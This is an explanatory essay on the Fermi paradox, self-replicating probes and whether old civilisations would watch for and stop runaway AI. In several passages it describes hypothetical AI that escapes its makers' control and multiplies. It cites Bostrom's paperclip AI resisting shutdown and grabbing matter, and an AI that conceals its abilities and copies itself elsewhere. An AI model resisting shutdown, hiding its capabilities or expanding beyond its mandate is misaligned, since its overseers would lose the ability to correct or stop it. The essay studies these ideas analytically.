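# Would Advanced Civilisations Try to Contain Runaway AI? Arguments from the Fermi Paradox

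## The Fermi paradox and self-replicating machines

According to the containment argument, a long-lived civilisation would watch the galaxy for runaway AI, meaning AI that escapes its makers' control and multiplies in pursuit of its own goals, and would stop it wherever it appeared. If so, any species that builds such machines, including ours, has to contend with older civilisations as well as the machines. The underlying premise, given by Lane (2025) in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, is that an advanced civilisation must survive to achieve any of its other goals, so it has reason to gather information about inhabited planets and to end potential rivals before they become dangerous.

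Other civilisations appear to have had the opportunity to arise and spread, yet nobody has found any sign of them or their machines. This tension, known as the Fermi paradox, is the starting point for the discussion.

### Fermi's question

The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the question over lunch at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory in New Mexico, probably in the summer of 1950. Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* collects the recollections of Fermi's three companions, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. On the walk to lunch they had talked about flying saucers and a magazine cartoon of little green men stealing New York's trash cans. At the table Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was, and the others laughed because they all understood that he meant extraterrestrials. York also remembered Fermi going through the chances of earthlike planets, life, intelligence and lasting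 technology, and concluding that visitors should have come long ago and many times over.

Fermi published nothing on the subject. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traces the phrase "Fermi paradox" to 1977 and argues that Fermi doubted interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens. Gray relies mainly on York's memory that Fermi thought interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort. But York told Jones that he was hazy about those remarks and that Jones should probably discount them, so Fermi's opinion is hard to recover. Gray has better evidence that the astronomer Michael Hart was the first to publish the argument "they are not here; therefore they do not ...".

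### Hart's argument from absence

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began with the observation, which he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. He sorted the possible explanations into four groups: space travel is infeasible, extraterrestrials choose not to come, they have not had time to come, or they came and left. He rejected all four and concluded that humanity is probably the first civilisation in the galaxy.

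Hart calculated that a fusion-powered ship could reach a tenth of the speed of light and brake at its destination if it set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel.

The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed would cross it in a million years. Hart imagined humanity sending expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years, with each colony later sending out its own. At that speed, the frontier would spread from the Sun through most of the galaxy in 650,000 years if no colony paused between voyages. If each colony waited about as long as its founders' voyage had taken, the time would roughly double.

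Hart rounded this up to two million years. The galaxy is around ten billion years old, or 5,000 times that. So if extraterrestrials exist but have not had time to reach us, the first starfaring species took about 5,000 of these intervals to appear, and humanity followed within one. Hart thought this too remarkable a coincidence to accept.

Hart raised what can be called the universality objection, that an explanation based on the choices of civilisations fails if a single one chooses otherwise. For example, the inhabitants of a planet of Vega might prefer contemplation to travel. That may explain why they stayed at home in one particular millennium, but their descendants might think differently, and so might the inhabitants of every other planet. Hart added that even a mechanism that worked 90 per cent of the time would not be enough.

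Gray points out that the argument assumes colonists would fill the galaxy quickly, settle Earth, and stay for millions or billions of years. Fact A also rules out less than it seems to. Hart could be confident that no one had colonised the Earth, but no one would have noticed a small, quiet machine in the asteroid belt.

### How a self-replicating probe works

Hart's colonists were living beings, and he mentioned robots in only one sentence of his paper, as a possible crew. In 1980, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler replaced the living colonists with machines. Ornstein (1982) observed in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* that this change removed both the cost of supporting humanoid travellers and the problem of their fragility.

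*More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, credits J. D. Bernal with an early version of the idea, a self-reproducing spacecraft he proposed in 1929. In 1974 Michael Arbib suggested machines that would reproduce each time they had travelled a fixed distance, so that they would spread outward in a sphere without thinning out. Tipler drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of a universal constructor, a machine that can build whatever its instructions describe, including itself.

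A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them to other stars. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, describes a probe that mines the asteroids around a star and uses the material to make several copies of itself, complete with computers and programs. Each copy then travels to another star and repeats the process. The parent can stay behind to study the system or contact any inhabitants.

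The builders of self-replicating probes would have to fund only the first ones. According to Tipler's 1980 paper, as quoted by Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, they need to send just enough probes to ensure that at least one copies itself at another star. If every probe then made two copies, the 37th generation would outnumber the galaxy's stars, assuming there are 100 billion. Wiley (2011) notes in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that the probes would carry on even after the society that sent them had died.

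Probes that cannot copy themselves explore the galaxy far more slowly than those that can. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) cites a calculation in which eight probes, each carrying eight smaller ones, took 2 per cent of the age of the universe to explore less than 4 per cent of the galaxy.

Distance, not numbers, sets the pace for replicators. Let D be the distance to cross, v the speed of a probe, d the length of one hop between stars, and τ (tau) the time a probe spends making copies before the next launch. The crossing time is then roughly

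T = D/v + (D/d) × τ

The first term is travel time and the second is the time spent at stops while the machines copy themselves. Crossing 100,000 light years at a tenth of light speed takes a million years, and hops of ten light years mean 10,000 stops. If copying takes a century at each stop, the stops add another million years. If it takes 10,000 years, they add a hundred million. Estimates of the total can therefore differ widely even when they assume the same travel speed.

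Wiley gives the published range as 4 million to 300 million years. Universe Today's *David Kipping has a new take on the existence of advanced life* gives shorter times, from 300,000 to 20 million years. The low end would require travelling at about a third of the speed of light with almost no stopping.

Tipler's later figures for present-day rockets contain an error. He allows a probe 40,000 years to reach the nearest star and 100 million years to cover the galaxy, but the nearest star is about four light years away, and at that speed a probe would take nearly a billion years to travel 100,000 light years. His argument still holds with the longer travel time. Centauri Dreams reports a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that probes moving at about the speed of the Voyager spacecraft could reach every star in the galaxy within two billion years, only a fifth of the galaxy's age.

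Tipler thought almost any motive, including curiosity, would lead a civilisation to expand into space, and that every species would eventually have to leave its dying star to survive. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) restates the survival motive for civilisations whose machines can run an industry in space unaided. Let V be the value a civilisation places on its own survival and heritage, p the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy it if it stayed in one place, and c the cost of keeping a backup elsewhere. Expansion is worthwhile when pV is greater than c, and the argument requires this to be true for only some civilisations.

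Wiley turned all this into an estimate of how many probes ought to be in the solar system already:

N = (number of societies ever to arise) × (fraction that launch probes) × (missions per society) × (fraction of the galaxy each mission reaches)

The low values were 100,000 societies, a tenth of them launching probes, one mission each and a hundredth of the galaxy reached. These give 100 probes, while the high values give 100 billion. The number of societies is a guess, and a range of nine orders of magnitude is too imprecise to be much use as an estimate. The equation is more useful for showing where people disagree. Tipler saw no probes and set the number of societies at zero. Someone who believes the galaxy is full of prudent civilisations has to set the fraction that launch close to zero instead.

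### What makes an AI runaway

Tipler's probe combines software that copies itself, machinery that builds copies of itself, and an AI with its own goals that controls both. Discussions of the subject often treat these three things as one.

Self-copying software is decades old. *More Recent Developments* describes the worm that Robert Morris released onto the Internet in 1988, and Tierra, a system in which small programs competed for memory and some evolved into parasites. Such programs can multiply only on computers that somebody else has built.

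Self-copying machinery is much harder. Konrad Zuse, a German computer pioneer, began work on an automatic assembly machine in the early 1970s as a first step towards it, but gave up in 1974. He described the difficulty in terms of the *Rahmen*, or frame, meaning everything a replicator has to get from its surroundings: energy, raw materials, prefabricated parts and tools. A laboratory can supply much of this, but a probe at an uninhabited star would have only rock, ice, gas and starlight, and would have to make everything else.

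An AI with its own goals, finally, need not copy anything. It could do great harm on one planet from a single building.

The danger to a galaxy requires all three conditions. Without self-copying software there is no mind to put into the next machine, and without self-copying machinery the AI cannot spread beyond its makers' industry. The need for an AI in command is less obvious, because a mindless constructor that failed to stop copying could presumably consume an asteroid belt. But to find ore in an unfamiliar planetary system, build a starship there, aim it at another star and cope with interference, a machine needs something like the human-level intelligence that Tipler assumed. If that intelligence still answered to its makers, they could stop it.

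Runaway AI is AI that pursues its own goals beyond its makers' control and copies or expands itself to do so. Spreading alone does not make an AI runaway. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) describes a scenario in which humans send out a self-replicating AI to find habitable planets and make them fit to live on, with a mandate to ensure humanity's survival. That AI ends up nearly everywhere, but it has not run away as long as it keeps to that mandate. The paper also uses "runaway" in an older sense, for an AI that keeps improving its own intelligence. Such an AI might never leave its makers' control or their planet.

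### The Great Filter and four readings of the silence

Lifeless matter must go through many steps to become a civilisation that visibly spreads through space: a suitable planet, the first living cells, complex life, intelligence, technology, and then survival for long enough to leave home. The Great Filter is whichever step or steps make completing this sequence very unlikely. Lane distinguishes an early filter, which prevents civilisations from arising, from a late one, which destroys them afterwards. Humanity would already be past an early filter but might still have a late one ahead.

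Lane explains why AI is an awkward candidate for a late filter, even though it seems a natural one. An AI that drove its makers to extinction would become their successor, just as able to travel and with the same reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. Their extinction would therefore explain the silence only if the AI also died out, stayed at home or kept out of sight.

This leaves four main positions on what the silence implies about runaway machines. The first is the restraint argument, which Carl Sagan and William Newman made in response to Tipler in 1983, that prudent civilisations do not build machines that replicate without limit. The second is the containment argument, that long-lived civilisations also watch for runaway AI made by others and stop it. The third is that self-replicating machines, known in the literature as deadly probes or berserkers, have already destroyed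 the civilisations we might otherwise have seen. The fourth is that nobody else is out there, so no one has built such machines or is ready to stop them.

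## Civilisations would refuse to build unlimited replicators

Once a self-replicating probe starts multiplying, its builders may be unable to stop it. According to the restraint argument, any civilisation able to build such a machine could foresee this danger and would refuse to build it.

### Sagan and Newman's reply to Tipler

The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman set out the argument in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence" (1983). Tipler had preferred the simplest explanation of the silence, that nobody else exists. According to Ellery's *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), Sagan started from the Copernican principle, the assumption that Earth is nothing special. If Earth is typical, other civilisations should exist, so Sagan and Newman had to explain why none had filled the galaxy with probes.

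They answered, according to Wiley, that probes could mutate. Visiting every star would require roughly 100 billion copies, and a single copying error might produce a machine that ignored its designers' limit on reproduction or returned to wipe out the home world. Its descendants would inherit the fault and spread until they had turned all the matter in the galaxy into probes. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* notes that they would also endanger any species they met. Tipler had conceded in 1980 that copies might mutate, but thought engineers could build in safeguards.

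The case for refusing holds even if a dangerous mutation is unlikely. The builders would gain information about other planetary systems, most of it thousands of years after launch, but they could lose their home planet and could not reverse the decision. Telescopes, radio and probes that do not copy themselves would satisfy much of the same curiosity without that risk.

Wiley complains that later studies of galactic exploration leave self-replicating probes out of their models altogether and cite the 1983 paper's argument as a reason.

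Some readers of *Physics Today* had already made this argument. The magazine published a short version of Tipler's case in April 1981 and a batch of replies in March 1982, alongside Ornstein's article. Science Frontiers' digest of the replies, *Don't build von Neumann machines* (1982), took its title from the readers' worries.

Gregory Benford, of the University of California, Irvine, gave the fullest version. He wrote that no template guarantees a perfect copy and that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines in flight. They might change their aims or compete with their makers for raw materials, and one might even return deranged and destroy the biosphere. He noted that Tipler's whole case depended on "the awesome power of unlimited doubling". He thought a society patient enough to plan research over a thousand years would surely take precautions against that power, either to protect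 its own future interests or to leave industrial materials for later life in the galaxy.

Benford allowed that such a society might still launch replicators if it kept them within a few hundred parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years) of home. He imagined thousands of these neighbourhoods in the galaxy, with little overlap. But the galaxy's disc has a radius of about 50,000 light years, so its area is only 2,500 times that of one neighbourhood. A thousand neighbourhoods would cover at most two-fifths of the disc, and the Sun could easily lie outside them all. Several thousand would leave few gaps, and the absence of machines here would again need explaining.

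Other correspondents thought civilisations would refuse for less dramatic reasons. The radio astronomer Frank Drake doubted that anyone would pay for a mission that might or might not accomplish something 100,000 years later. Michael Gerver, a fusion researcher, could easily believe that fewer than one species in ten billion would spend $30 billion on a project with a 10,000-year wait.

Eric Jones, who later collected the memories of Fermi's lunch, and fellow Los Alamos scientist Barham Smith asked how anyone could guarantee that replicators would not turn on their makers. But they expected people to travel to the stars themselves, and in their simulations human descendants filled the galaxy within 100 million years. The restraint argument may therefore explain why there are no machines here, but it doesn't answer Hart's question about the missing colonists, because a civilisation that feared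 replicators could still send settlers.

### How fast unlimited replicators would grow

To support their warning, Sagan and Newman calculated that a single probe could convert the entire mass of the galaxy into copies of itself within two million years if the number of probes grew exponentially, according to Bertolami's *Cosmological thinking* (2010).

The number of doublings follows from the masses. Take a probe of 10 tonnes, or 10⁴ kg, and a galaxy of 2 × 10⁴² kg. The total mass of the probes has to increase by a factor of

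2 × 10⁴² / 10⁴ = 2 × 10³⁸

Since 2¹²⁷ is about 1.7 × 10³⁸, this takes about 127 doublings. To complete them in two million years, the probes need to double only about once every 16,000 years.

Changing the starting figures makes little difference. Much of the galaxy's mass is dark matter, which no known machine could use, and most of the rest is hydrogen and helium. But if only a thousandth of the mass were usable, the probes would need ten fewer doublings. Starting with a 1,000-ton probe, the size Tipler gave in his reply to the letters, would cut another seven.

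The machines would do nearly all their damage at the end. After 69 doublings, or 1.1 million years, they would weigh as much as the Earth, and after 87 as much as the Sun. Ten doublings before consuming the whole galaxy, they would have consumed about a thousandth of it, and the rest would go in the last 160,000 years. A civilisation that waited for obvious damage would therefore be acting very late.

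Growth cannot stay exponential for ever, because the probes have to travel to fresh material. If they move at speed v, then after time t they can have reached only the stars within a distance vt of home. The volume within reach is

(4/3)π(vt)³

Doubling the time makes the volume the probes can reach eight times larger. Under exponential growth, doubling the time squares the number of probes, so a thousand becomes a million. The probes eventually run short of material, and their numbers can then grow only as fast as the frontier advances. The galaxy is a fairly thin disc, so once the probes have spread farther than its thickness, the region they can reach grows as an area, and doubling the time only quadruples it. Wiley compares the expansion to a bacterial culture spreading across a petri dish.

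Whether this invalidates the two-million-year figure depends on the probes' speed. To cross 100,000 light years in that time, they must average a twentieth of the speed of light, including stops. Hart's fusion ships could do this if they did not stop for long, but a probe as slow as Voyager could not. After 1.6 million years it would be about 90 light years from home. If its descendants had kept doubling on schedule, they would by then need more mass than all the stars within that distance contain. Wright calculated that probes travelling at Voyager's speed would take up to two billion years to reach every star in the galaxy, a thousand times longer than Sagan and Newman's figure.

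The speed limit means the machines would spread more slowly than the simple calculation implies, but it does not protect a planetary system once they arrive, because they can keep doubling there until the local material runs out.

### Rational AI and quiet expansion

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov relies on the rationality of the builders' AI, whereas Sagan and Newman relied on the wisdom of the builders themselves. In a May 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, Popov argued that civilisations become too complex for their members to steer and so delegate more of their major decisions to AI. Sergey Ivliev, who has a doctorate in mathematical economics, summarises the argument in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. As Tomaswick (2026) puts it in *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, a truly rational system would reject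 romance, conquest and prestige as reasons to travel. If those were the main motives for spreading through the galaxy, the AI would see no point in it.

Popov's version does not require anyone to fear a disaster. It also suggests why very different species might behave alike, since rational advisers everywhere could reach the same conclusion. But rationality helps a planner pursue its goals without determining what they should be. An AI serving a species that wanted to spread as widely as possible would work out how to do it, and a runaway AI with a use for unlimited matter would have a strong reason to expand.

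Ivliev accepts that AI would abandon prestige projects but thinks it would still want backups. Small probes could carry a civilisation's knowledge, and perhaps genomes or embryos, to other stars. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, the kinetic energy of a 10 kg probe is

E = ½mv² = ½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

One probe's kinetic energy is roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. A real mission would use more, because some energy is lost at launch and the probe has to brake on arrival. Ivliev imagines sending one probe a year until each of the 10,000 or so stars within 100 light years has been sent one. The kinetic energy of all 10,000 probes together is less than a thousandth of the energy humanity now uses in a year.

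On arrival, each probe would make two or three more from local material, until there were between a million and a billion probes. Ivliev calls for local audits of the copying, conditions under which it must end, and a way for the home civilisation to shut down any probe. In answer to Sagan and Newman, he argues that the danger of uncontrolled replication is a stronger reason to control it than to stay at home.

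Two copies per probe is still exponential growth. Tipler's probes made no more than that and outnumbered the galaxy's stars within 37 generations. Ivliev's probes stay limited in number only because they follow a rule to stop. If 10,000 probes double each generation, they reach a billion in about 17 generations, and every lineage has to stop copying itself by then. A mutation that disabled the rule would recreate the danger Sagan and Newman described, and an order from home to stop would take a century to reach a probe 100 light years away.

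The low energy estimate may also apply only to a machine simpler than a self-replicating probe. In the 1982 letters, Drake put the minimum mass for such a probe at hundreds of tons, and Tipler assumed a thousand. Tipler's probe, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, would have ten million times the kinetic energy of Ivliev's. Miniaturisation has surely closed some of the gap, but a 10 kg package that can hold an archive is much easier to imagine than one that can build a starship.

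With a cost this small, almost any risk of catastrophe satisfies Ivliev's condition for expansion, pV > c, where V is the value of survival. But the condition leaves out the possibility that the backups themselves cause the catastrophe. Let q be the chance, over the same period, that the programme produces runaway replicators, and D the harm they would do. The condition then becomes

pV > c + qD

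If runaway replicators would destroy the civilisation that launched them, D is at least as large as V. With c close to zero, the backups are then worth sending only if p is greater than q, that is, if they guard against a larger risk than they create. A civilisation could reasonably decide either way about probes that copy themselves. For probes that cannot, q is close to zero, so the case for sending them is strong. Prudence may therefore rule out unlimited replicators, but it gives no reason to expect a galaxy without any probes.

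Ivliev draws a similar conclusion. He calls universal refusal "a strong assumption" and thinks it more likely that no old civilisation with the necessary industry ever arose within our reach. He uses restraint to explain why such machines would be hard to see if they existed, not why they are absent.

### One exception is enough

Hart's universality objection is especially strong here. It rests on the idea that alien species will not all behave the same way, which the writer David Brin called the principle of non-exclusiveness, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes*.

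Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, make the same complaint about theories in which civilisations destroy themselves. If only 99 per cent of them did so, that would do little to resolve the paradox. For the restraint argument, suppose there have been N civilisations able to build unlimited replicators, and each has an independent chance x of doing so. The chance that nobody does is

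(1 − x)ᴺ

| Civilisations able to build replicators | Chance that none does, if each is 99% likely to refrain | Reliability each needs for an even chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 99.93% |
| 100,000 | effectively zero | 99.9993% |

The last row uses the lowest number of societies in Wiley's estimate. At that number, even one reckless society in 100,000 would probably be too many.

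Each civilisation also has to keep refusing for as long as it lasts. If the chance of somebody launching a replicator is one in a million each century, a civilisation that survives for a million years has about a 1 per cent chance of launching one. A faction, a company or a lone enthusiast could do it, since one machine is enough. Ellery expects every technologically capable species to develop self-replication because it is the most economical way to explore, so the temptation would also be widespread.

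Someone might also release a cancerous replicator on purpose. Wiley sets this possibility aside because neither Tipler nor Sagan and Newman had it in mind, which is fair in a dispute about copying errors. But anyone who claims that no such machine exists anywhere has to rule out malicious builders as well as careless ones.

The best reply is that the civilisations' choices are not independent. Every species that wants to survive has the same reason to fear unlimited replicators, whereas a taste for contemplation might be peculiar to one planet. There may also be a selection effect. Benford expected self-reproducing machines to cause trouble on Earth in the twenty-first century, long before anyone sent them to the stars. If other species go through the same stage, the careless ones may die out at home, so that only those that have learned caution go on to travel between stars.

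This makes widespread restraint more believable, but some civilisations might still be exceptions. A civilisation that had learned to control replicators at home might be confident enough to launch them. Replicators might also destroy the civilisation that built them and could then spread into space on their own.

A physical obstacle would be a better candidate for a universal explanation, because it would stop every civilisation regardless of what it wanted. Drake (1985) discusses the possibility that space contains undetected particles about a centimetre across, which would be lethal to a ship moving at a few per cent of the speed of light, but he notes that studies of meteors do not support the idea. Dobler, in a paper summarised in *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), proposes combining several partial explanations, each for a different kind of civilisation. Restraint could then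 account for prudent civilisations, and extinction or lack of interest for others, but the explanations together would still have to cover every civilisation.

An exception would also be far more serious here than in Hart's original argument, where a species that chose to travel would only become a neighbour to those that stayed at home. An unlimited replicator released by one species can consume the planets of all the civilisations that declined to build one. Restraint can therefore explain the silence only if something prevents the exceptions. The prudent civilisations have the strongest reason to do this, by watching for replicators built by others and stopping them before they spread.

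## Civilisations would watch for runaway AI and stop it

The universality objection is much weaker against the containment argument than against the restraint argument. The restraint argument fails if one civilisation in thousands builds an unlimited replicator, while the containment argument needs only one civilisation to act, provided it is old and capable enough to police the rest. Lane similarly argues that a single civilisation that hunts in silence makes its whole region dangerous, whether or not its neighbours know it is there.

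### The containment argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A civilisation that has already survived for a very long time cares about its future over similarly long periods.
2. A runaway AI released anywhere within reach would eventually arrive and threaten that future.
3. Stopping the AI costs least at the start, before it has left its home planet.
4. A long-lived civilisation can detect such an AI and stop it in time.
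5. Therefore a long-lived civilisation would watch for runaway AI and stop it.

Lane suggests in *Self-Preservation and Information* that a sufficiently long-lived society might treat a risk a million years away much as humans would treat one a century away. Economists describe such attitudes with a discount rate, r. A loss t years away counts for e^(−rt) times as much as the same loss today. At 1 per cent a year, a loss a century away counts for 37 per cent as much as one today. To give the same weight to a loss a million years away, a society would need a rate 10,000 times lower, or one part in a million a year.

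Lane expects very low discount rates because individuals who could live for thousands of years would have a personal stake in the far future. But a society with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of dying out from some other cause will almost certainly be gone within a million years, so it has little reason to worry about a threat due then. The premise therefore applies only to societies that have become very safe from other causes of extinction.

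Such a society would have a lot to lose. Lane cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so this implies at least 10¹⁶ future people on Earth over the next billion years. A civilisation that could outlive its star would have even more to lose.

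A runaway AI would be easier to stop before it leaves its planet, while there is only one target. If it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and stops only briefly, it can reach the 10,000 or so stars within 100 light years in a little over a thousand years, and a civilisation trying to stop it would then have to clear it from every one of them.

The argument depends mostly on the other two premises. If runaway AIs tend to stay at home or die out, nobody needs to police them, and if nobody can find and reach them in time, wanting to stop them makes no difference. The argument also assumes that at least one long-lived civilisation exists within range and would rather stop the AI than hide from it or use it.

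### Lane's dual-goals hypothesis

Nobody can know what an alien civilisation ultimately values, so Lane starts from instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve its other goals. Two of these, self-preservation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any purpose. Lane borrows Bostrom's example of a computer whose only aim is to make paperclips. It would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips, and it would try to control as much matter as possible.

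Lane argues that information is the resource most worth acquiring from other stars. Shipping materials from another star would cost more than producing them at home, whereas information weighs almost nothing. An inhabited planet is full of information that no one could work out from theory alone, such as its living things, art and inventions. Lane mentions Velcro, which George de Mestral invented after burdock seeds stuck to his clothes. A planet without hooked seeds might never produce anything like it.

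The goals of survival and learning conflict when an old civilisation discovers a young one. Lane imagines a debate between Defenders, who care mainly about survival, and Explorers, who mainly want to learn. The Defenders veto any greeting because it would help others find their home. But both groups agree to spy, which gives the Explorers information and lets the Defenders avoid attacking an opponent whose abilities they do not know.

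The spying has to be secret. A young civilisation that discovered its observers might change its plans, making what they had learned useless. It might also interfere with them, copy their technology or broadcast their location to someone stronger. Contact would change its culture too, making it less informative to study.

Lane expects hidden probes near the planet to keep watching until the danger from the planet exceeds the value of what they can still learn. They would then "terminate" the threat, by which Lane means taking whatever action is sufficient to remove it, not necessarily killing everyone.

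Rapid progress in AI brings that moment closer. Lane takes the idea of a "technological explosion" from the novelist Liu Cixin, who pointed out that humans developed their technology in about three hundred years, an instant on the scale of the universe. AI would speed up development further, so observers could no longer judge the danger from what a planet can do today. Lane imagines a civilisation 100 light years away receiving the signals we send now. It would learn that we have a violent history, have put weapons in space, are searching for other civilisations and are developing AI.

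A civilisation 100 light years away would receive Earth's signals a century after they were sent. If it then sent a ship at a tenth of the speed of light, the ship would arrive 1,100 years after the signals left Earth. The civilisation would have to guess what humans and their machines would be like by then. This is a good reason to keep observers nearby and give them authority to act.

Lane's rule for when to act can be written as an inequality. Let I be the value of another year's information, V the value the watchers place on their own future, and r the chance that waiting another year allows the planet to become a threat they cannot stop. They should act once

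rV > I

However, V is enormous. If it is worth 10¹⁶ lives and r is only one in a billion, waiting a year means an expected loss equivalent to ten million lives. Another year of alien biology and music seems unlikely to be worth that much. A civilisation that watches its neighbours because it takes the long view therefore seems to have a reason to destroy them at once.

Lane answers that watchers who are sure they can end the threat quickly can wait, because r stays close to zero until late. This is plausible for a civilisation that develops slowly. But watchers could be much less sure of stopping an AI that improves itself quickly, conceals its abilities and can copy itself to another planet. Cautious watchers would therefore act before such an AI existed.

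They would also care little whether the AI obeyed its makers, because a powerful AI could threaten them whether it served an ambitious species or only itself. Lane remarks in a footnote that superintelligent AI might destroy its creators but "would leave the galactic threat environment unchanged". Lane's hypothesis is thus a case for containing any civilisation that advances too far, even one that fully controls its AI.

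### Fear, protection and shared norms

Watchers might have other reasons to intervene, and their reasons would affect what provoked them and whom they spared.

In Liu's novel *The Dark Forest*, civilisations attack each other out of fear, like armed hunters in a forest who shoot whatever they find. The dark forest hypothesis rests on three claims. Civilisations that are far apart and very different cannot establish trust. A harmless civilisation can become dangerous before its neighbours notice. Whoever strikes first has a decisive advantage, because the victim may never learn where the attack came from. Lane cites an analysis in which striking without warning is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no civilisation can do better by changing its strategy alone.

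On Earth, rivals can learn to cooperate through tit-for-tat, where each side copies the other's last move. Lane doubts this would work between species that cannot interpret each other's moves, because one misunderstanding could start an endless series of reprisals.

But an attack can expose the attacker. Suppose a civilisation thinks its neighbour, if left alone, will destroy it with probability h. It also thinks there is a probability s that striking first will attract a third civilisation that destroys it. If survival matters more than anything else, it should strike only when h is greater than s. Lane accepts that attacking would appeal most to a civilisation that believed it was among the first. Later arrivals might prefer to hide, in which case fear would lead only the oldest civilisations to police others.

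Lane's main objection to the dark forest hypothesis is that humans still exist. The typical potentially habitable planet is about two billion years older than Earth, and life on Earth has never hidden. A civilisation that cared only about survival could have sent probes to destroy it long before humans built radios. Lane's watchers, by contrast, have a reason to spare a planet as long as it is harmless.

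Some civilisations might intervene to protect others. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (2011), Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman distinguish selfish civilisations, which value only their own lives, happiness or other goods, from universalist ones, which value these things equally wherever they occur. A universalist civilisation that valued civilisations for their own sake would prefer humanity to survive. But it might attack us if it thought we would destroy other civilisations and doubted that it could change our behaviour.

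Baum and colleagues think such an attack would be most likely early in our expansion, since a civilisation may become harder to destroy as it spreads. They add that others may only now be able to notice our growth, because greenhouse gases are changing the spectrum of Earth's atmosphere.

They were writing about human expansion, but a machine that turns planets into copies of itself fits their description of a threat much better than human settlers do. Its makers would probably be among its first victims, so universalist watchers would have good reason to stop the AI and spare the people who built it, whereas frightened watchers might destroy both to be safe. Baum and colleagues point out that even a universalist civilisation might destroy us if it wanted to maximise the number of lives and could support more of them with our resources.

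Civilisations might also act to uphold shared norms. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more entities whose preferences prevail on the largest scale. Its members might be galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs, gods, or the operators of a simulation we live in. They might share norms because advanced societies come to hold similar values, or because each predicts what the others would do and adjusts its conduct to match. Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a good cosmic citizen that respects these norms and cooperates with the host.

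Such norms would still allow some AI. Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence, since it would be better than humans at working out and following the norms. The host might even object to delays that made it much more likely we would never build it. But the host would probably not want an AI that was quarrelsome or sought unlimited resources. Norms would therefore give the host a reason to contain runaway AI in particular, while Lane's watchers might act against any powerful newcomer.

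Much of Bostrom's argument, however, concerns places the host does not directly control, where it has to influence the inhabitants indirectly rather than police them. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, objects that the idea rests on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced AIs would want, whether aliens would be rational and expansionist, and whether such different minds would think alike. If they do not think alike, some civilisations will ignore the norms and somebody will have to enforce them.

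### If the watchers are AIs

Any civilisation old enough to police the galaxy may itself be an AI. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) assume that every civilisation that avoids destroying itself eventually produces superhuman AI. If so, any aliens we encountered would most likely be machines.

Alex De Visscher, in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, estimated the odds using the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the chances of planets, life, intelligence and technology, and by how long civilisations last. De Visscher ran one version for biological civilisations and one for AIs, which included building an AI as an extra step. Each version drew the unknown factors at random from wide ranges at least 100,000 times. In the base case, AIs lasted a median of a million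 years and biological civilisations a median of a thousand.

| Assumptions about the Milky Way | AI dominates | Biological life dominates | No detectable intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% |
| Biological civilisations last as long as AIs | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% |
| AIs last for a median of 100 million years | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% |
| Very few planets are habitable | about 25% | about 13% | about 62% |
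| Life is extremely unlikely to begin | 3.5% | 1.5% | about 95% |

AI comes out ahead of biology in every row, but this depends heavily on a counting rule. De Visscher classed the galaxy as dominated by AI whenever the equation gave more than one AI, no matter how many biological civilisations it gave, reasoning that AIs would spread much faster. When both kinds lasted equally long, the median number of biological civilisations was about 100 times that of AIs, yet 48 per cent of runs still counted as dominated by AI.

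Watchers that were themselves AIs could hardly object to AI as such. De Visscher expects an AI that met a biological species to see it as neither a threat nor a resource, and to ignore or study it. If two AIs met, they would try to absorb each other's intelligence and would merge. An old AI might value a new one whose algorithms were different enough to be worth learning from. De Visscher infers that a network of merged AIs would contain no rogue AIs.

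This inference does not account for conflicting goals. Two AIs can pool their knowledge even if their goals differ. But if one aims to turn the galaxy into paperclips and the other aims to preserve it, the merged system must favour one goal or compromise. A new AI on a single planet would have little bargaining power against a network spanning thousands of stars. Merging on the network's terms would be a form of containment for the new AI.

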